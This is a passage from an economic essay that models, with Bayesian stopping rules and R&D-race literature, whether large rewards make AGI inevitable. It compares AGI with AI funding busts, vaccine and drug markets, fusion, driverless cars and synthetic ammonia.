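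Let $p$ be the probability, before the search begins, that the goal is feasible, and let $h$ be the hazard rate. If the goal is feasible, the chance of going $T$ years without success is $e^{-hT}$. The probability of success by year $T$ is therefore

$$P(T) = p\,(1 - e^{-hT}).$$

Money can raise $h$ by paying for more researchers, computers and experiments. As $h$ or $T$ grows, the part in brackets approaches 1, so $P$ approaches $p$ but never exceeds it. The value of $p$ reflects people's uncertainty about whether the goal is feasible. Spending can reduce that uncertainty but can't affect whether the goal is feasible.

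Each year of failure is evidence that the goal is infeasible. After $t$ years without success, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of feasibility:

$$p_t = \frac{p\,e^{-ht}}{p\,e^{-ht} + 1 - p}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the goal is feasible but researchers have not yet reached it. The denominator adds the probability that the goal is infeasible. If $p$ is 0.7 and $h$ is 0.1, the probability that the goal is feasible falls to 68 percent after one year of failure, 59 percent after five years and 24 percent after twenty.

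The more likely a trial is to succeed if a technology works, the more a failure should lower our belief that it works. *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) gives an example in which firms begin 90 percent sure that a technology works. If each trial of a working technology had a 10 percent chance of success, fifty failures would reduce their belief to about 4 percent. If each trial had only a 1 percent chance, the same fifty failures would reduce it to 84 percent. So seventy years of AI research without AGI is weak evidence that AGI is infeasible, because for most of that time researchers had so little computing power that their chance of success was probably close to zero even if AGI is feasible. Failure at today's level of spending would be much stronger evidence.

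Someone who starts out certain that AGI is feasible will remain certain no matter how long efforts to build it fail, because if $p = 1$, the formula gives $p_t = 1$ at every $t$.

### When a funder gives up

Suppose the search costs $c$ a year and success is worth $V$ on the day it comes. One more year of searching brings an expected gain of roughly $p_t h V$, so a funder who cares only about profit stops once

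$$p_t < \frac{c}{hV}.$$

Belief only falls while the search is failing, so a bet that has stopped being worthwhile will not become worthwhile again if the funder simply keeps trying. Halac and colleagues derive the same rule for firms racing for a prize that goes entirely to the winner. Writing $p^*$ for the stopping belief $c/(hV)$, the chance of success before the funder gives up is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}.$$

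Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is 0.7, $h$ is 0.1, and the search costs $1 trillion a year, about twice the combined capital expenditure that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta forecast for 2026.

| Value of the prize | Belief at which the funder stops | Years of search | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | Never starts | 0 | 0% |
| $20 trillion | 50% | 8.5 | 40% |
| $50 trillion | 20% | 22 | 62.5% |
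| $100 trillion | 10% | 30 | 67% |
| $1,000 trillion | 1% | 54 | 69.7% |

Of 100 hypothetical projects like this, each with a $20 trillion prize, 40 succeed, 30 fail because they are infeasible, and 30 are feasible but fail because their funders give up too soon. With a $100 trillion prize, about 27 of those last 30 would also succeed. No prize could make the infeasible projects succeed, so the chance of success never reaches 70 percent.

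A $100 trillion prize is also hard to justify. At a 10 percent discount rate, it would require $10 trillion of profit a year forever, which is more than the highest estimate of AGI developers' yearly revenue in the earlier table. A $20 trillion prize would require $2 trillion a year, which is more plausible but still enormous.

If doubling the budget doubles the hazard rate, then $c/hV$ stays the same and the funder stops at the same belief. The search takes half as long, but it costs the same in total if it fails and still has a 40 percent chance of success. Keller and colleagues prove more generally that when no breakthrough comes, the total amount of searching depends only on the beliefs at which it starts and stops, not on its pace.

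Doubling the budget raises the chance of success within four years from 23 percent to 39 percent, so success tends to come earlier. This matters a lot for predictions of AGI by 2030, but not for the claim that someone will build it eventually.

How long a funder keeps paying also depends on how optimistic they are at the start. With the $20 trillion prize, an investor who began 99 percent sure that AGI was feasible would keep paying for 46 years. If the methods being tried could never produce AGI, that investor would spend $46 trillion before stopping.

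### Whether ideas get harder to find

We have assumed so far that a given budget produces the same hazard rate every year. If researchers find the easier ideas first, the same budget will produce a lower rate over time. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested this by dividing the growth rate of various technologies by the research effort behind them. It measured effort mainly as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers.

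Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 6.8 percent a year in chips, by about 5 percent a year in seed yields, and at a rate similar to that of seed yields in treatments for cancer and heart disease. For the United States as a whole, they found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while its productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady.

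Suppose the hazard rate in the worked example falls by 5 percent a year while the budget stays the same. The hazard over all future years then adds up to only $0.1/0.05 = 2$, so even a funder who never gave up would have at most a $0.7 \times (1 - e^{-2})$, or 61 percent, chance of success. A funder who follows the stopping rule has a lower chance. With the $20 trillion prize, the search ends after about four years and has a 22 percent chance of success instead of 40 percent. With the $100 trillion prize, it lasts about 25 years and has a 53 percent chance.

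Applying these figures to AGI is a loose analogy, because Bloom and colleagues measured long series of improvements to things that already worked, whereas AGI might need only a few large discoveries. The history of chips also gives the inevitability claim some support. Progress got much harder, but customers wanted better chips enough that the industry could pay for 18 times the effort, and density kept doubling. A funder can offset falling research productivity in this way as long as revenue grows fast enough.

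Other economists dispute the finding itself. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked patents at American firms over 45 years and found that patents per research dollar had increased on average. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, the average firm's ratio has risen by about 50 percent since 1977, although the data are too noisy to be sure it rose at all. The number of breakthrough patents per research dollar has tripled. These are patents whose text differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on them. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a separate study of American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, also found that returns to research had risen sharply.

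Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth, so they would count a good seed that farmers never planted as a failure of research. Counting ideas directly, as Fort and colleagues try to do with patents, better suits a question about discovery, but a firm can patent more without discovering more. The 61 percent ceiling is therefore a poor forecast, though it is a reasonable warning about what diminishing returns could do.

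### What rivals learn from one another

In the simplest models, having more companies pursue AGI speeds up the search but does not change its eventual chance of success.

In Halac and colleagues' race, every firm sees when a rival succeeds, so until someone does, each firm knows that the others are failing too. Everyone's belief therefore falls faster when more firms take part. They all quit when their belief reaches $c/hV$, the same threshold as for a single firm. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) describes a similar process in which firms grow pessimistic, cut their research budgets and may leave the race.

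In the model of Keller and colleagues, once one player shows that the risky machine works, all of them can use it. The group would do best to search for longer than a lone player would, because a success benefits everyone. But each player would rather let the others do the searching. In the symmetric equilibrium, where all players follow the same strategy, they stop searching when their belief that the machine works falls to the level at which a lone player would stop, however many players there are.

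AI is probably somewhere between these cases, since rivals can copy part of what a leading company discovers. In both cases, though, adding competitors does not change the total chance of discovery, assuming that either every firm's approach works or none does. If companies' methods differ enough, a new competitor can succeed where all the others were bound to fail.

Secrecy can prolong a search if successful firms share the prize. Halac and colleagues consider a contest in which nobody learns of anyone else's results until the end, when everyone who succeeded splits the prize equally. A firm that has failed for years can still hope that a rival has succeeded, which would mean that the goal is feasible and half the prize is still available. If two firms each spend $1 trillion a year and each have a hazard rate of 0.1, this arrangement raises the chance of winning a $100 trillion prize from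 67 to 69 percent, but each firm has to be willing to search for about 23 years instead of 15. Secrecy without prize sharing has the opposite effect, because firms fear that someone else has already won.

News of a partial success can draw many more researchers into a field. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, points out that a rival's progress hurts a firm's chance of winning but is also evidence that the project can be done. Dosis and Muthoo give the example of superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. In 1986 Bednorz and Müller announced a ceramic that did this at 35 kelvin, which had seemed impossible. After another team presented results at around 90 kelvin the following year, hundreds of scientists rushed into the field.

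Players also have an incentive to seek partial successes because these can draw others in. In Keller and Rady (2010), *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, a pioneer may keep experimenting past the point where it would have quit alone, because its results could bring back other players, whose work would then help the pioneer. Partial successes therefore strengthen the case for inevitability, provided there are some to find.

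A larger prize does not always mean more research, and in special cases it can mean less. In Dosis and Muthoo's model, two firms must each complete a research stage and then a development stage, and the first to finish wins the whole prize. A firm that falls behind drops out if the prize is modest but stays in if it is large enough. The continued competition makes the first breakthrough less valuable to the firm that achieves it. As a result, when the prize is just large enough to keep the trailing firm in, both firms give up on the research stage sooner than they would for a slightly smaller prize.

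### Sales that pay for the search

The most important omission from the basic model is income from products that fall short of the goal. Suppose these earn $b$ a year. The search then really costs only $c - b$, and the funder stops at

$$p_t < \frac{c-b}{hV}.$$

With the $20 trillion prize, sales that cover half the cost extend the search from 8.5 to about 19 years and raise the chance of success from 40 to 60 percent. If sales cover 90 percent of the cost, the search lasts 38 years and the chance rises to 68 percent. If sales cover the full cost, the funder has no financial reason to stop.

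This supports the inevitability claim more than any plausible increase in the prize would, and Anthropic's sales already cover nearly all of its operating costs. But the formula assumes that the products and the path to AGI depend on the same research. If customers mainly want cheaper and more reliable versions of existing models, a company can have a large research budget and a low hazard rate for AGI. The income also has to last, and even unlimited funding would not produce AGI if the company's approach could not work.

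### New approaches

The discussion so far treats the set of approaches as fixed, but in practice researchers whose method is failing look for another one. Suppose the first approach has a 70 percent chance of being feasible and a second, unrelated approach has a 50 percent chance. The chance that at least one is feasible is $1 - 0.3 \times 0.5$, or 85 percent. A third unrelated approach with a 50 percent chance would raise it to 92.5 percent.

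The 70 percent ceiling need not be permanent, because money can pay people to look for new approaches, and a well-funded field can try many at once. But the ceiling rises more slowly if the approaches share a weakness. If they all lack the same unknown ingredient, trying three may be little better than trying one, and researchers may learn little more from three failures than from one.

Promising results can also raise an investor's confidence in an existing approach. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 70 percent chance that AGI is feasible, and that a particular milestone has a 60 percent chance of being reached if it is and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. Reaching the milestone would raise the investor's estimate to 87.5 percent, and missing it would lower the estimate to about 54 percent. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the average is still 70 percent. The investor may well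 become more confident as results come in, but cannot count on it beforehand. An investor who expected the results to raise the estimate on average should have started with a higher one.

Recent AI progress may justify a starting estimate well above 70 percent. AI systems that do research could also raise the hazard rate, perhaps by a lot, and so make a long search much cheaper. Both would make AGI more likely, but both depend on the technology, and a large reward cannot bring them about by itself.

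### The funding cuts of the 1970s and 1980s

Funders of AI have lost patience before. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to take over every human function in an organization. AI research then had very few funders. According to the National Academies, most American federal support came from the Defense Department, chiefly its research agency ARPA (later DARPA).

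The early funding cuts were narrower than many accounts suggest. In 1966 a scientific panel known as ALPAC published a damning report on machine translation, and American funding for it dried up. Britain's Science Research Council then asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. His 1973 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, supported industrial automation and the study of the brain, but opposed funding the ambitious attempt to join them in a science of machine intelligence. Lighthill presented this as a lay person's independent view after two months of reading and discussion. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, writes that the council commissioned the review to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh.

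In the same year, Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. Congress was worried about military influence over universities, and its decision had little to do with whether AI was feasible. Funders can therefore stop funding research for reasons that the stopping rule doesn't include.

Meanwhile, the field kept growing. Haigh found that the AI group of the main American computing society grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, a period that supposedly included the worst years of the "first AI winter". Membership measures interest, not money, but the growth shows that a few prominent funders can pull out without ending a field.

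The collapse of the late 1980s was much more serious. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, begins its account with expert systems, programs that applied hundreds of hand-written rules taken from human specialists. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to configure customers' orders, and said that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied. Japan launched its Fifth Generation computing project, and in 1983 DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising military applications including self-driving vehicles. The programme was based on the assumption that existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved.

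That assumption about feasibility proved mostly wrong. Speech recognition went well, but other projects disappointed. DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, and it redirected its computing research toward high-performance numerical work. Budget cuts contributed too. Companies found that software meant to replace experts required them to hire new ones. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other firms could afford anything similar. The market that was supposed to fund further research shrank.

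Drew McDermott of Yale had warned of almost exactly this in 1984, including the failure of the vehicles and the start-ups. He had also imagined researchers hurriedly renaming their projects. In the following years, work that would later count as AI did continue under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition.

AI came back in the 2010s largely through neural networks, which learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. The leading AI textbooks of the earlier boom had ignored or dismissed them. *Between the Booms*, Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, credits the loss of faith in the dominant methods with making room for new ideas. DARPA-funded vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon, though cancelled, became a foundation for later self-driving cars. The hardware for neural networks came partly from the video game market. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever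 and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network they had trained on two gaming graphics cards.

More money for expert systems in 1987 would probably have prolonged work on the wrong approach. AI's later revival needed a different approach, much more computing power, and researchers who had kept working while the rewards were small.

### Whether stopping only delays AGI

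Defenders of the inevitability claim can find support in this history. Funders withdrew, but the field survived and far more money eventually returned. On this view, even a severe crash would only postpone AGI.

This reply has to assume that AGI is feasible by some approach that people will eventually try. The return of funding after 1987 shows that AI became useful and popular again, but it cannot establish that assumption, because the search for AGI may still meet an insurmountable obstacle.

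It also needs a reason for the search to restart. The basic model provides none, because belief stays where it was when the funder gave up. Something outside the search has to change, most likely the cost. If the funder with a $20 trillion prize quits after 8.5 years and the yearly cost later halves, the search becomes worthwhile again for another 11 years, and the total chance of success rises from 40 to 60 percent. News from elsewhere could also help. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) includes free background information, such as published patents and journal articles, which arrives even when no one is paying for the search, but also gives each funder a reason to wait.

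Restarting must also be practical. In Dosis and Muthoo's model, firms can leave a race and return freely, while Moscarini and Squintani assume that sunk costs make return impossible. Restarting AI research after a crash would be possible but difficult. Published methods would survive and data centres could be used for other work, but teams would break up and chips would soon be out of date.

Even endless revivals of the search would not guarantee AGI if they shrank fast enough. If AGI is feasible, the chance that someone ever builds it is $1 - e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the hazard added up over all future years. That chance reaches 1 only if $H$ grows without limit. In the $20 trillion example, the first search contributes about 0.85 to $H$. If every later revival contributed half as much as the one before, $H$ would never exceed 1.7. The chance of ever building AGI would then be at most 82 percent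 if it is feasible, and 57 percent overall.

Perhaps none of this will happen. Computing may keep getting cheaper, knowledge may keep accumulating, and each revival may be larger than the last, as the current one has been. If so, it is reasonable to think AGI will come eventually, provided it is feasible and nobody permanently prevents it. But this argument is very close to Bostrom's conjecture, which depends on continued research, not on a large reward.

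## What happened when other large markets waited for a scientific breakthrough

Schmookler's case for demand-pull, which drew on a century of railroad patents, assumed that, given the state of science, any industry could have as many inventions as it would pay for, at about the same price as any other. In *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg replied that inventions are easier to make in some industries than in others, because the sciences behind them advance at different speeds. For example, people had wanted cures for infectious diseases for centuries, but most of the cures came only after biologists and chemists had worked out what caused the diseases.

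Mokyr (1997), in *Induced Technical Innovation and Medical History*, extends Rosenberg's point. He writes that doctors in 1850 were hardly better than Galen in the second century at understanding, avoiding and curing disease, even though the previous hundred years had transformed energy, transport and farming. A few treatments worked, but people had found them by luck and could not build on them. For example, doctors who knew that quinine cured malaria also gave it to patients with other fevers, where it did nothing. Edward Jenner introduced smallpox vaccination in 1798, and almost a century passed before anyone conquered another disease by vaccination.

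These markets lacked a sufficient supply of knowledge, meaning what science and engineering make possible at a given time, regardless of what buyers would pay. *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion* (Thirtle and Ruttan, 1986) quotes Rosenberg's demanding standard for showing that this supply matters in its own right. It requires evidence that science advances at least partly for reasons other than economic need, that this affects what inventors can do and when, and that invention therefore costs more in some industries than in others. Medicine before 1850 seems to meet this standard. In the 1830s nobody could buy a cure for cholera at any price, while an English factory owner could buy a better steam engine every few years.

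### Needs and market demand

An obvious objection to the medical example is that most sick people in 1800 were poor, so they needed cures but could not have paid for the research. Rosenberg himself later insisted on this distinction between need and demand, in a review with David Mowery of the studies most often cited as proof that demand drives innovation. *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (Mowery and Rosenberg, 1979) concluded that many of the findings were invalid, largely because the researchers had defined "demand" so broadly that it included almost any influence on an inventor.

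*A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) reviewed eight studies and found that every one confused market demand with the endless list of things people want. People need a thing whenever they would be better off with it, but market demand exists only when buyers will pay a particular price for a particular quantity. Mowery and Rosenberg therefore proposed a stricter test, which requires evidence that the demand curve shifted. If demand explains the timing of an invention, buyers should have become willing to pay for more of it than before.

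One of the best-known demand-pull studies looked at successful innovations within companies and traced 45 percent of them mainly to market factors, 30 percent to manufacturing and 21 percent to a technical opportunity. It then added the first two figures and attributed three-quarters of the innovations to demand. But a factory manager's wish for a cheaper process is different from a customer's willingness to buy. The sample also left out ideas that failed, so it could not show how often strong demand had produced nothing. Innovations can also be hard to classify by origin. In another demand-pull study, the researchers gave one another the same facts about an innovation and disagreed about where it had come from.

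The findings also depended on how far back researchers looked. A Defense Department study of 20 major weapons systems found that military need had motivated most of the important research behind them, but it looked back only 20 years. Thirtle and Ruttan report that studies going back much further found a far larger role for basic science.

The distinction only partly weakens the medical example, because some people in 1800 could pay for a cure and still could not get one. Nathan Rothschild, probably the richest man in the world, died in 1836 from an infected abscess that a cheap antibiotic would now cure.

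The review also supports a more modest version of demand-pull. Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that demand is necessary for innovation, but not that it is sufficient. Thirtle and Ruttan still considered demand a powerful reason to invest in research. They found only one study that tested both explanations together, by the economist F. M. Scherer. It confirmed Schmookler's link between investment and inventions in capital goods, but found a considerably weaker link in industrial materials. Scherer could explain the differences between industries noticeably better when he added a measure of how rich each industry's knowledge base was.

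By Mowery and Rosenberg's test, the world's wage bill is poor evidence about when AGI will arrive. Employers in 1926 would also have paid handsomely for a machine that could do any desk job. The changes since then have mostly been on the supply side, in computing power, data and methods. Sales of existing AI models show real market demand, but only for those models.

### What extra profit bought in medicine

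To isolate the effect of demand, an economist needs an event that makes some products more profitable for reasons unrelated to science. Acemoglu and Linn used the ageing of the baby boomers as such an event and measured its effect by counting new drugs. Other economists have used changes in health policy and asked what kind of research the extra profit pays for.

*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studied three American policies that raised the expected return on vaccines for six diseases. In 1986 the government set up a compensation fund that protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began covering flu shots in full. Officials wanted more people to get existing vaccines, and were not trying to encourage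 new ones or responding to a technical advance.

Finkelstein compared the six diseases with 26 others that the policies had not affected. Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 clinical trials a year for each of the six, and the policies added 1.2 to 1.3 more. For each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue, companies spent about 6 cents more a year on development.

She found no detectable increase at earlier stages, either in preclinical trials, which test a vaccine on animals, or in patent applications. In an earlier version of the paper, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, she described the response as the commercialization of existing technology. The timing supports this description, because clinical trials increased within about a year, too soon for companies to have invented much. Nearly all of the increase in the first three years also came from firms that already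 sold a vaccine. People in the industry told her that companies routinely shelve vaccines after preclinical trials if they don't look profitable. Companies apparently resumed work on some of these vaccines when the market grew.

Her evidence on early research is weaker than it sounds, as she acknowledges. Her estimated effect was an extra 0.115 preclinical trials a year per disease, with a standard error of 0.173. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.22 to 0.45, and the average disease in the sample had only 0.46 preclinical trials a year. The data rule out a response as large as the one in clinical trials, but not a near doubling of early research.

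The flu policy had the most promising result. In 2003, ten years after the policy began, regulators approved the first new flu vaccine since 1978, a nasal spray that was 85 percent effective in healthy adults. The best vaccine of 1993 had been 58 percent effective. Finkelstein valued the improvement at about $4.3 billion a year, assuming regulators would soon approve the spray for the elderly, but it is still approved only for people under 50.

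Medicare Part D, a prescription drug benefit that Congress passed in 2003 and that took effect in 2006, provided a larger test. In *Does consumer demand pull scientifically novel drug innovation?*, Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla (2022) used it to study whether extra demand leads companies to new science. They scored each drug by how many earlier drugs had used the same scientific approach, meaning the same biological target and way of acting on it. They also calculated the share of prescriptions for each condition that went to Medicare patients. Part D should have raised expected sales a lot for dementia and heart failure and hardly at all for acne, so they could estimate its effect by comparing new trials across such conditions.

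The extra trials mostly tested familiar science. *Expected Profits and The Scientific Novelty of Innovation*, a 2020 draft of the paper, estimated that Part D increased trials of the most heavily used approaches by 106 percent between 2012 and 2018. Trials of approaches nobody had used before increased by only 14 percent, and that increase did not appear until 2015. *Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation*, a 2014 study of biotechnology products by the same three economists, found most of the effect in diseases that already had several treatments.

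Still, 14 percent is more than nothing, and the draft contains some evidence that demand encourages exploration. In preclinical work, the increase was spread more evenly between familiar and novel approaches. Companies seem to have been willing to try new ideas in relatively cheap early tests but less willing to take them into expensive human trials. Part D was also a modest change for an industry with more than $400 billion in yearly US revenue, since only about 5 million people gained drug coverage they had not had before. A much larger reward might have a different effect. Novel science can be hugely profitable, as it was with sofosbuvir, Gilead's cure for hepatitis C, which got the highest possible novelty score.

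In AI, the nearest equivalent to a familiar approach is scaling, which means improving models with more computing power, data and parameters but broadly the same methods. If scaling is enough to reach AGI, the drug studies support the inevitability claim, because companies respond quickly and strongly when they already know what to try. If AGI needs a new idea, the studies suggest that only a small part of the extra money will go toward finding it.

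### Alzheimer's disease

Few products that don't yet exist are in as much demand as a drug that stops Alzheimer's disease. The World Health Organization estimates that dementia cost the world $1.3 trillion in 2019, and Alzheimer's is the most common cause of dementia. Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues estimated in 2022 that companies had spent $42.5 billion on clinical-stage Alzheimer's research since 1995, more than half of it on the large final trials. Cummings had earlier found that 99.6 percent of the candidate drugs tested between 2002 and 2012 failed.

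The obstacle is that nobody knows for certain what causes Alzheimer's disease. Since the early 1990s, most companies have followed the amyloid hypothesis, which holds that a build-up of the protein amyloid-beta in the brain sets off the damage. Many drugs aimed at amyloid failed, but it was hard to tell why. The hypothesis might have been wrong, the drugs might have removed too little amyloid, or the patients might have started treatment too late, since amyloid begins to accumulate a decade or more before symptoms appear. Each attempt to find out took years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

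Continued research eventually produced drugs with a small benefit. In 2023 American regulators gave full approval to lecanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid. In its main trial it slowed decline by 27 percent over 18 months, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and some doctors doubt that patients would notice. It can also cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. A similar drug, donanemab, followed in 2024. As of 2026, no approved drug stops or reverses the disease.

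Both sides can cite this history. The prospect of a huge reward kept companies working through two decades of failure, as people who think AGI is inevitable would expect. But it also kept most of them on one approach, and more than thirty years of work have produced a treatment with modest benefits and no cure.

### An HIV vaccine

In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the American health secretary, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than four decades later there is no licensed vaccine. Funders have spent more than $15 billion on the search since 2000.

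The usual way to make a vaccine is to imitate an infection from which people naturally recover. This doesn't work for HIV because almost nobody recovers from it unaided, so researchers have no successful immune response to copy. The virus also mutates extremely fast, hides the vulnerable parts of its surface behind a layer of sugars, and soon inserts its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects. In 2009, researchers reported that a vaccine had cut infections by 31 percent in a trial with 16,000 volunteers in Thailand. A modified version failed in South Africa in 2020, and Johnson & Johnson's candidate failed in its last large trial in 2023.

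This case is weaker evidence about markets than the Alzheimer's one, because governments and charities supplied most of the money. Many of the people at greatest risk live in poor countries and could never have paid much for a vaccine. Their need was urgent, but market demand, in Mowery and Rosenberg's sense, was only moderate.

Patients in rich countries take HIV drugs for life, and companies, by contrast, have developed dozens of these. One of them, Gilead's lenacapavir, does much of what people wanted from a vaccine. In a trial that reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women who received it by injection twice a year became infected. Investment has not produced an HIV vaccine, but it helped produce a fairly good substitute by a route that biologists already understood.

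### Fusion power

Fusion is much more clearly possible than either medical goal, since the Sun runs on it. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades, but as of 2026 no fusion plant sells electricity.

The main difficulty in fusion is holding fuel at more than 100 million degrees together long enough to release more energy than the machine consumes, because the fuel is turbulent and tends to escape. A commercial plant would also need walls that can survive years of neutron bombardment and a way to make its own tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a pellet by hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. This was a milestone in physics, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

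ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in France, has come to symbolize the delays. Its estimated cost has risen from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion, and in 2024 its managers postponed full operation with deuterium and tritium fuel until 2039. Private investors had also put about $10 billion into fusion companies by mid-2025.

When critics say that money failed to produce fusion power, its supporters reasonably reply that governments never provided enough. In 1976 American officials drew up five possible budgets. They expected a demonstration plant by about 1990 under the largest budget and never under the smallest. Actual funding has been below the smallest for most of the years since. Governments had little reason to hurry, because a fusion plant would sell the same electricity as a gas turbine or a solar farm. The electricity market is enormous,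 but the reward for a new way to generate electricity is only what it saves over the existing ways.

### Driverless cars

In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle could finish a 142-mile desert course. The best vehicle travelled 7.4 miles. The next year five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo. The obstacle from then on was reliability. A car that handles ordinary traffic also has to cope with a mattress on the motorway, a police officer waving it through a red light, and thousands of other rare situations.

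Rare failures are slow to measure as well as hard to fix. If a car has a probability $f$ of causing a death on any given mile, its chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-f)^n$. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than $f$, a company needs enough death-free miles to bring this down to 0.05, which works out at about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{f}.$$

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers in the United States, which was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. They found it would take 275 million miles, or more than twelve years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

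Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021. In October 2022 it shut down Argo AI, the company it was funding to build the technology, and Bloomberg Businessweek ran the headline "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere". General Motors gave up on its robotaxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

The headline now looks wrong. By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, with nobody in the driver's seat. It still operates only in areas it has prepared for, and staff can give a car guidance in situations it can't handle alone, so a car that can drive anywhere a person can does not yet exist. But people who concluded in 2022 that the problem was insoluble were wrong. Many investors who had been right about the technology still lost their money.

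### Ammonia from the air

The Haber–Bosch process is the kind of success that would support the inevitability claim. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat unless chemists learned to make fertilizer from nitrogen in the air, because the natural supply, mostly from Chile, would run out. Armies also wanted nitrogen compounds for explosives. In 1913 the German company BASF opened a factory at Oppau that made ammonia from air.

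By the time BASF committed serious money, in 1908 and 1909, chemists already knew a great deal. They knew the reaction,

$$\mathrm{N_2 + 3H_2 \rightleftharpoons 2NH_3},$$

and they had the thermodynamics to calculate how far it would go. Four molecules of gas turn into two, so squeezing the mixture favours ammonia. While the share of ammonia is small, it rises in direct proportion to the pressure. Fritz Haber had measured only about 0.01 percent of ammonia at ordinary pressure and 1,000°C, which was commercially useless. But at 200 atmospheres and 600°C the equilibrium share is about 8 percent, which is enough if the plant removes the ammonia and sends the remaining gas round again.

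Chemists therefore knew that the goal was reachable and that they still needed a catalyst to make the reaction fast enough at those temperatures and a vessel that could withstand the pressure. Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol demonstrated a small working apparatus in July 1909. At BASF, Alwin Mittasch's team ran thousands of tests to find a cheap iron-based replacement for Haber's scarce osmium catalyst. Carl Bosch found that hot hydrogen was making the steel reactors brittle and solved the problem with a soft iron lining. The factory opened in September 1913.

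In 1900 Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the leading chemists of his time, thought he had made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, and he offered the process to BASF. Bosch, then a new employee, showed that the ammonia had come from nitrogen already in Ostwald's iron catalyst. Demand for ammonia was much the same in 1909, but by then Haber and his rival Walther Nernst had measured how much the reaction could yield.

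### How AGI compares

Alzheimer's, HIV, fusion and driverless cars are famous partly because they disappointed people, so they can't be used to estimate how often large markets fail to produce what buyers want. The 26 comparison diseases in Finkelstein's study are a fairer sample. Each was included because a company started a vaccine trial for it between 1983 and 1999, regardless of the result. Thirteen of them had no approved vaccine when she wrote. Regulators have since approved vaccines for human papillomavirus, malaria and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), but most of the other ten still have none. That is a poor record for more than twenty years, though some of these markets were small and vaccines are very different from AGI.

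The RSV vaccine also shows that a long wait can end suddenly. In the 1960s an experimental version made infants sicker when they later caught the virus, and two of them died. Companies had a large market and no safe way to serve it until 2013, when researchers, many of them at the US National Institutes of Health, worked out the shape a crucial viral protein takes before the virus fuses with a cell. Ten years later regulators approved two vaccines within a month of each other.

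AGI differs from most of these goals in ways that should make it easier to reach.

| Goal | Earlier evidence that it was possible | Time needed for one serious test | Sales along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's cure | Little | Years | Drugs that ease symptoms |
| HIV vaccine | Little | Years | Almost none |
| Fusion power | The Sun | Seconds to run, but a decade or more to build a large machine | Almost none |
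| Driverless cars | Human drivers | Minutes for a trip, hundreds of millions of miles to prove safety | Driver-assistance systems |
| Synthetic ammonia | Haber's measurements | Hours | None, but BASF had profits from dyes |
| AGI | Human brains | Hours for a small model, months for a large one | Tens of billions of dollars a year |

An AI researcher can test as many ideas in a week as an Alzheimer's researcher may get to test on patients in a whole career, which is a handful. In the probability model, faster tests raise the hazard rate, and income from existing products lets a company keep searching for longer. AI developers have both of these advantages, as well as far more money. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta expected to invest about $500 billion in 2026, nearly twelve times what companies spent on Alzheimer's trials in a quarter of a century, although only part of that $500 billion pays for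 research.

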